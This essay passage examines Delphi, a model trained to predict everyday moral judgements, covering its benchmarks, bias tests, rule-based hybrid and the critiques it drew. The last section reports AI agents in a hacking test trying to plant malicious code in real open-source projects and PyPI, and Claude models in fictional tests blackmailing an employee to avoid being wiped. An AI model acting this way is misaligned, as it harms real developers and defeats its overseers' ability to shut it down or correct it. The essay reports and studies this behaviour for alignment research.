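Delphi had another advantage: it was the only model in the table trained on the Norm Bank. The others had to infer its conventions, for instance that eating apples is labelled discretionary rather than good. Thirty examples raised GPT-3's labelling accuracy from 52.3% to 68.9% in free-form mode and from 68.1% to 82.2% in yes/no mode. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model much about morality, so the gain probably came from showing it how the labels are used.

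Jiang and colleagues conclude from the comparison that developers need to teach AI systems explicitly from "moral textbooks," but one of their experiments weakens that conclusion. Training on about 1,400 examples, a thousandth of the data, gave 86.9% accuracy, and the full dataset raised this only to 93.2%. Like COMET, Delphi may have learned mainly how to express what the model already contained. Varied examples helped more than simple ones. A mixture that included actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7%, while a set seven times larger, made up only of bare actions such as "speaking", gave 87.1%.

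The group also wrote 259 situations by starting with a simple action and adding or changing details. These test whether a model revises its judgement when the facts change, which the ratings of COMET's answers do not. Delphi rates mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as okay "if you live in the middle of nowhere." GPT-3 tended to keep its first answer as the details accumulated. Delphi was right on 88.7% of the situations, while GPT-3 scored 75.4% with three examples in its prompt and 72.6% with thirty. The 16-point lead the group reports is over the lower GPT-3 score.

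Adding a detail always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change matched 74.5% of the time. However, the researchers wrote the situations themselves, and most are short and about familiar activities.

### Newer models without a Norm Bank

The other models in that comparison are all old now. By 2025, general-purpose models could predict everyday norms very well without special training. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors, such as laughing or reading, with 15 settings, such as a bus or a job interview. Together, 555 Americans rated all 555 combinations, with each person rating 50 on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then had four models estimate the average rating for each combination.

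GPT-4.5's estimates missed the average rating by 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 participants' own ratings did. When the team rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, to match the participants' scale, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were still closer to the average than 96.0% to 99.6% of participants.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human participants. The models estimated an average, while the participants gave their own views, so a participant with unusual views counts as inaccurate even if they know what others think. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared standard, but they agree that a future study should give models and participants the same task. They also credit the result to learning from text alone, which goes too far because such models also learn from human judgements during post-training.

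The models tended to err in the same direction. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because people thought of hymns and scripture. The study covers only American norms and did not use the Norm Bank, so its results can't be used to rank these models against Delphi. But it shows that developers no longer need a dedicated dataset of moral judgements to predict everyday American norms well.

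The evidence on moral values is less consistent. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely, and notes that training mostly on English text can skew models toward Western values. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found a gap between models' value judgements and people's that grows as models become more capable. Kirgis used the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory to elicit judgements from many models, and compared them with those of a representative national sample.

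*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models almost always side with the majority on dilemmas about self-driving cars, whereas people are divided. The models' judgements also depend on the language of the prompt. These findings may disagree partly because the researchers asked different questions. Strimling and colleagues had models predict what Americans think, while Kirgis had them give their own judgements. A model could predict most Americans' views accurately and still disagree with them.

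### Using Delphi inside other systems

Delphi is UNICORN with added training on the Norm Bank, so comparing them on other tasks shows what that training added. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned both on 100 examples of hateful and harmless posts from Twitter. Delphi then recognized hate speech with 71.0% accuracy and UNICORN with 66.5%. On questions about duties from the ETHICS benchmark, again after 100 examples, Delphi scored 49.6% and UNICORN 24.7%. These scores are low partly because a model earned credit only if it answered all four questions in a group of similar ones correctly. Some of what Delphi had learned carried over to both tasks, though neither was entirely new to it, because the Norm Bank already contained offensive posts and other scenarios from ETHICS.

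The group also used Delphi to steer a version of GPT-2 that wrote five-sentence stories. The story model received the first sentence and proposed five possible next sentences. For each proposal, Delphi estimated the probabilities that the story so far, with that sentence added, was morally positive or negative. The system subtracted the negative probability from the positive one, kept the proposal with the highest score (or picked at random among several with near-perfect scores), and repeated the process until the story was complete.

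Raters compared 100 such stories with ones that a sentiment classifier had similarly steered toward cheerful sentences. In one, a boy called Javier sees children playing handball. The classifier's version ends with him happy to have made them jealous, while Delphi's ends with his parents proud of him. The Delphi stories scored 51.3 for care toward others, compared with 39.3 for the cheerful ones, and writing quality was about the same. A preference for happy sentences therefore does not explain the whole effect.

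In another project, from 2022, researchers including Choi used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions. The agents learn by trial and error which typed commands earn rewards, but the rewards may not reflect whether a command would hurt anyone. Delphi's ratings add that information. In both the stories and the games, another program produces the options and Delphi only rates them, so Delphi can only affect the choice among those options. The size of its effect depends on how much weight the system gives to its ratings.

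### The failures that the group measured

To look for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property." They assumed that everyone should have every right, and counted any disagreement by Delphi as a failure. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences, or about 105. The failure rate was 6.1%, or about 30 sentences, for the 13 identities that concern social and economic status, such as homeless people and the rich. Delphi made no errors on gender or sexual orientation.

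Some of these failures may be correct descriptions of an unjust world, such as the rejection of "people from North Korea have the right to leave any country". Most of them disappeared when the group changed "have" to "should have", which made clear that the sentences were about an ideal. The failure rate fell to 0.2%, or about 15 sentences. The remaining failures, some of them about homeless people and North Koreans, are harder to excuse.

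To train an improved version, Delphi+, the group used about 78,000 questions that the public had put to Delphi's online demo, most of them about gender, race or other identities. At least three workers checked and corrected each answer. Adding these corrections to the Norm Bank cut the failures on the original wording to 0.7%, or about 55 sentences, with almost no change in accuracy on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues regard this as a step toward the other end of Rawls's method because the researchers chose the topics with justice in mind, though crowdworkers still made the judgements.

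Delphi's judgements about other cultures' customs are only sometimes accurate. It correctly rates greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it rates eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean and offensive. The few Americans who wrote most of the Norm Bank would have had little reason to mention this rule.

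Delphi also makes errors unrelated to culture. Jiang and colleagues found that it rates practicing the drums as acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rates torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as okay. Harmless or positive words can also lead Delphi to rate a terrible act as acceptable, such as genocide "if it creates jobs." The accuracy scores don't reflect how serious such errors are, because a mistake about genocide counts the same as a mistake about drums.

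### Adding rules to Delphi

The group's hybrid version tries to prevent such errors by checking Delphi's answers against each other and against stated moral rules. The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the morality that thoughtful people use every day in ten principles, such as not killing and not causing pain. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the method with the query "mass genocide for greater good":

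1. GPT-3 rewords the query, for example as "mass genocide in the name of the greater good." A parser splits it into the action, "mass genocide", and the purpose, "achieve a greater good."
2. Delphi labels every version and part. It rates the original query as neutral, both rewordings and the action as negative, and the purpose as positive.
3. COMET infers what the event involves. The system searches these inferences for words that bear on Gert's rules and derives further judgements from them. All six are negative, including two from "do not kill."
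4. The system marks pairs of judgements that contradict each other. The neutral label for the original, for example, conflicts with the negative label for a rewording that means the same.
5. A solver looks for the most consistent set of judgements, and the majority in that set decides the answer, which here is negative.

In the last step, *xᵢ* is 1 if the solver keeps judgement *i* and 0 if it drops it. The weight *wᵢ* is 3 for Delphi's label of the whole query or a rewording, and 1 for any other judgement. The solver makes this sum as large as possible:

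Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *xᵢⱼ*, where *xᵢⱼ* ≤ 2 − *xᵢ* − *xⱼ*

The first part rewards keeping judgements. The second covers the contradictory pairs, and *xᵢⱼ* can be 1 only if the solver drops at least one judgement of the pair. Dropping a judgement therefore raises the total score only if the number of remaining judgements it contradicts is greater than its weight. The neutral label for the original query has a weight of 3, so it would have to contradict at least four. The solver hardly matters in this example, because nine of the eleven judgements are negative and would win a vote anyway. The correction comes from asking the question in several ways and adding the rules.

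The hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi alone on difficult and morally charged questions from the public demo, but 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. That trade-off is reasonable if mistakes on the difficult questions would do the most harm. A person can also trace the hybrid's answer to the judgements behind it and change a rule that seems wrong, which Delphi's weights do not allow.

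However, the researchers had to choose the rules, the words that trigger them and the weights, which brings back the value choices that the bottom-up method was meant to limit. Jiang and colleagues say they do not endorse Gert's theory over others and that different rules would also work. The correct answer to each difficult question in the test was whatever most of five annotators chose, so the gain shows that rules help a model predict people's judgements. Rawls wanted principles that could overrule those judgements when people share a prejudice, and the test cannot measure whether the rules do this because it treats the majority as correct.

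## Whether predicting moral judgements makes AI safer

Choi's group put Delphi online on 14 October 2021, the day it released the first paper about the model. Anyone could type in a situation and read the verdict. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) recounts that social media users almost immediately began posting answers that exposed flaws in Delphi's moral reasoning. For "Aborting a baby", an early version output "It's murder." Jiang and colleagues give "black people walking towards you at night" as an example of a query Delphi got wrong. The group changed the website to make clear that the demo was only for research, and updated the software to stop racist and sexist judgements. By version 1.0.4, the answer on abortion had changed to "It's acceptable."

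A better model would have avoided the worst of these answers. But critics also raised objections that would apply even to a model that predicted people's judgements perfectly.

### Description and guidance

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue that Delphi is normative whatever its makers intend. A moral judgement is a claim about how people ought to act, so a system that outputs one for any situation prescribes conduct. They point out that the 2021 Delphi paper marked some of Delphi's answers as "approximately correct", including one that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee, which doctors disagree about. A purely descriptive project would have measured only whether people hold this view.

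The difference matters most where people disagree. A survey can record a disagreement, but Delphi gives one answer, and its training favors the common view. Talat and colleagues contrast moral opinion with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average guess came very close because there was an actual weight to estimate. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against the Roma, and averaging their opinions would only reproduce the prejudice. Societies have abandoned views like this through argument and dissent, but nobody can argue with Delphi. Nobody is accountable for its judgements either. The crowdworkers can defend what they wrote, but they don't control the new judgements that the model produces from it.

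Jiang and colleagues reply that they published the judgements without necessarily endorsing them, and that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authority on people's daily decisions. The demo carried a similar warning: "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans."

This is a good answer to the claim that predicting a moral judgement always means prescribing it. A pollster who reports that most voters support the death penalty has not endorsed it. But Delphi outputs "it's wrong" with no mention of whose opinion it predicts, and people can easily take the prediction for a judgement. In one experiment, participants put moral questions to Delphi through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They gave both versions high scores for moral competence and considered them trustworthy. They also found that Delphi gave no reasons for its decisions, and they hesitated to rely on such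 systems in future.

The reply that Delphi only describes people's opinions fails when Delphi steers other software, such as story generators, game-playing agents and chatbots. Nobody evaluates its predictions before these programs use them. If Delphi predicts that people would disapprove of an option, the program becomes less likely to choose it, so the prediction works as a rule of conduct. Choi's group also relied on a norm when it tested Delphi for prejudice, because it counted any denial of a human right as an error, even if people would have agreed with the denial.

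One could defend these uses by arguing that common opinion is a better guide for a story generator than no guide. This claim is plausible but normative, and whoever installs Delphi has to defend it for their particular use. It is much harder to defend where the majority may be prejudiced.

Talat and colleagues would rather leave moral decisions to people than to machines. They think developers can build in protections against particular harms, much as a seat belt protects passengers without any grasp of ethics. Jiang and colleagues consider regulation and human supervision incomplete safeguards because modern AI systems are too fast, too complex and too widely used. Built-in protections suit harms that a developer can foresee, but Choi's argument started from harms that nobody thinks to list, and an agent that acts on its own will encounter some of those.

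### Predicting verdicts and reasoning about cases

Someone who accepts common opinion as a moral guide may still doubt that Delphi has learned to reason about morality. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare it to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Such a system would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and predicting people's answers would not make it competent at mathematics. Kilov and colleagues describe Delphi as a good model of common moral intuitions that lacks the deeper competence needed for moral reasoning.

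Most research has tested only the predictions. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one test the models' verdicts, and 52 compare them with a reference answer, such as the opinion of crowdworkers. Only 33 ask the model for a justification, and none of those checks whether the justification produced the verdict. Three papers examine whether a model can detect that it needs more information. The clearest example is ClarifyDelphi, a later system from Choi's group that generates questions before giving a verdict.

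Nearly all the papers also give the model a short case with everything irrelevant already removed. Snoswell and colleagues liken this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest.

Kilov and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12 cases from published research. For each case, the models had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information that would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the team kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the selected human answers on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features.

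For a second experiment, the team wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Now three of the six models did significantly worse than people at finding them. The team reports each model's strength as a number β, with the human answers set at zero. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β))

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35 in the second, a moderate drop that means raters would prefer its answer about 41% of the time instead of 53%. The models are now old, and 12 cases is a small sample. Professional philosophers did no better than the public in the second experiment, so either philosophical training doesn't help with such cases or lay raters don't reward it.

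The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness, because nothing settles a moral dispute the way a proof can show that most people are wrong about division. Talat and colleagues insist on this point when they discuss the ox. Snoswell and colleagues therefore suggest judging a model by whether it is reasonable instead. Its verdicts should fall within the range that reasonable people accept, it should give sound reasons for them and treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. Delphi does badly by this standard because it gives no reasons and its verdict on drumming changes between 12:15 and 12:30.

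### Whose norms?

Fraser and colleagues studied which moral outlook Delphi had learned from its examples. They used three questionnaires that psychologists give to people, rewriting the items as statements that Delphi could accept or reject. One questionnaire has 44 items about what makes an action right or wrong. The team tested each of these in ten wordings because Delphi's answers depend on phrasing. They gave one point for each answer that supported the item and half a point for each neutral answer.

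| Questionnaire | What it measures | Delphi's result |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Whether morality rests on individual rights, social ties or religion | Autonomy first, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | The weight of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Concern for everyone equally, and willingness to harm some people for the greater good | Full marks for equal concern, no support for harming people |

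Delphi's answers resemble those that young, liberal and highly educated Americans tended to give in earlier studies, and the annotators who wrote its training data seem to have come largely from that group. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers reflect its annotators' views.

Delphi's judgements clearly lean toward its annotators' outlook, but the team's other tests suggest that they don't follow a consistent moral philosophy. The team gave Delphi five stories about acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. People whose morality centers on individual rights usually don't condemn these acts, but Delphi labeled all five wrong. It also labeled 11 of 16 odd but harmless acts wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. It rated diverting a runaway streetcar to kill one person instead of five as acceptable, though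 it had rejected every questionnaire item about harming some to help others. The questionnaires may also have measured something other than values. On one of them, Delphi agreed with every statement but rejected almost every direct negation, so the team had to distinguish its values by how it responded to words like "sometimes" and "rarely".

The abortion answers are a simpler example of the problem. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 Pew Research Center poll in which 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal in all or most. No single verdict can describe such divided opinion, so the update replaced an answer that offended one side with one that offended the other.

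Jiang and colleagues point to pluralistic alignment, which Choi's group helped define, as a way forward. It aims to make AI systems reflect the range of human values instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers, so on abortion it would explain both main positions and the ones in between. A steerably pluralistic model answers from the perspective the user chooses, such as a Catholic's or a secular liberal's. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population does, so if asked Pew's question many times, it would favor legal abortion about 59% of the time. The paper also presents evidence that standard post-training can make models worse at matching a population in this way.

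All three improve on Delphi as descriptions, but they don't settle what a machine should do. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable and which perspectives a user may choose. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do if 70% of people consider an action right and 30% consider it wrong. In a large online experiment about self-driving cars, most participants preferred that a car hit overweight people rather than athletes. An accurate record of that preference is not a reason to build it into a car. Steering is more useful for deciding what to do, because it lets the people a system serves choose among reasonable values. However, only 13 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested it.

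If different companies' models had different outlooks, users could get some pluralism by choosing among them. Liwei Jiang, who led the work on Delphi, worked with Choi and others on *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which tested how much models differ. The team collected about 26,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, each with many possible good answers, and compared many models' responses. A single model tended to repeat itself, and models from different companies gave strikingly similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the results were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest compared time to a weaver.

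AI models can use similar metaphors without having similar morals, but another finding bears more directly on values. The team had 25 people rate each answer in a set, and found that the automatic graders developers use in training matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed. Training with such graders could push models toward a single preference in those cases. Choi's hope for many AIs with different values therefore requires more than having many companies build them.

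### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Choi attributes the paperclip disaster to a machine that doesn't understand human values, but Nick Bostrom, who devised the example, worried about a machine that might understand them very well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy, and which does so by putting electrodes in their brains. The AI may know that its programmers didn't mean this, but that gives it no reason to stop, because its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant. It might even use the knowledge to hide its plans.

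Rob Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) argues that building a machine that can work out what people want is a separate problem from making it act on the answer. By the time a machine is clever enough to solve the first problem, it may already have other goals and no incentive to change them. If this is right, Delphi's knowledge could make a machine better at predicting disapproval without making it more inclined to avoid what people disapprove of.

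Snoswell and colleagues make the same distinction for today's language models, and judge that these models understand morality far better than they act on it. They see this partly as an opportunity. Recognizing a good answer is usually easier than producing one, so a model that judges conduct well could grade another model's behavior during training. A predictor like Delphi could then help make AI safer, provided the training also changes how the other model behaves outside the tests.

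When a system misbehaves, it can be hard to tell whether it lacked knowledge or disregarded it, as in a July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. Its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 cases in 122 attempts in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its task by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. It created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the project's maintainer to help. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

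It is unclear from the paper how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but apparently thought the developers were part of the test. A system that believes it is attacking characters in an exercise may have good norms but be wrong about the facts.

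Anthropic investigated separate incidents involving its own models and found a problem somewhere between ignorance and indifference. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the case that worried the company most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. A model that discounts inconvenient evidence in this way does not simply lack knowledge, and teaching it more about norms would not obviously help.

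These incidents support Choi's fear that a capable system will pursue its goals in harmful ways. They don't settle whether her explanation is right, because none of this evidence shows whether the models understood the norms they were breaking.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence on that point, using fictional scenarios that tempt older Claude models to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often recognised it as blackmail. One noted that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead, reasoning that its goal was important. Choi's explanation doesn't fit this case, because the model could name the norm it was about to break. Her remedy of teaching norms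 explicitly must therefore involve more than teaching a model to give the right verdict.

Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of such tests on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice cut it to about zero, using a twenty-eighth as much text as examples resembling the tests had needed for a similar result. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit of its behavior, whereas training on scenarios like the tests had improved test scores without a matching improvement on such audits.

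This is the best evidence in favor of Choi's remedy. The advice never showed the model itself resisting temptation, but what the model learned about other people's dilemmas carried over to its own conduct. So explicit moral teaching can affect behavior, at least when it changes the model that acts. However, the advice gave reasons, unlike the short verdicts Delphi learned, and the quality of the reasons made most of the difference. The rate of misbehavior was 19% when the researchers left out the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles.

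Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover only some situations, and the July incident supports this warning. They wrote in May that Anthropic had used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which presumably includes Mythos 5. The fictional dilemmas made the temptation obvious, whereas the hacking test was a long technical task, which may partly explain why the training did not carry over.

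The advice also followed a document Anthropic wrote, its "constitution" for Claude, rather than the judgements of a crowd. Choi's group had tried to avoid this kind of top-down method, partly to keep the developers' own values out of the machine.
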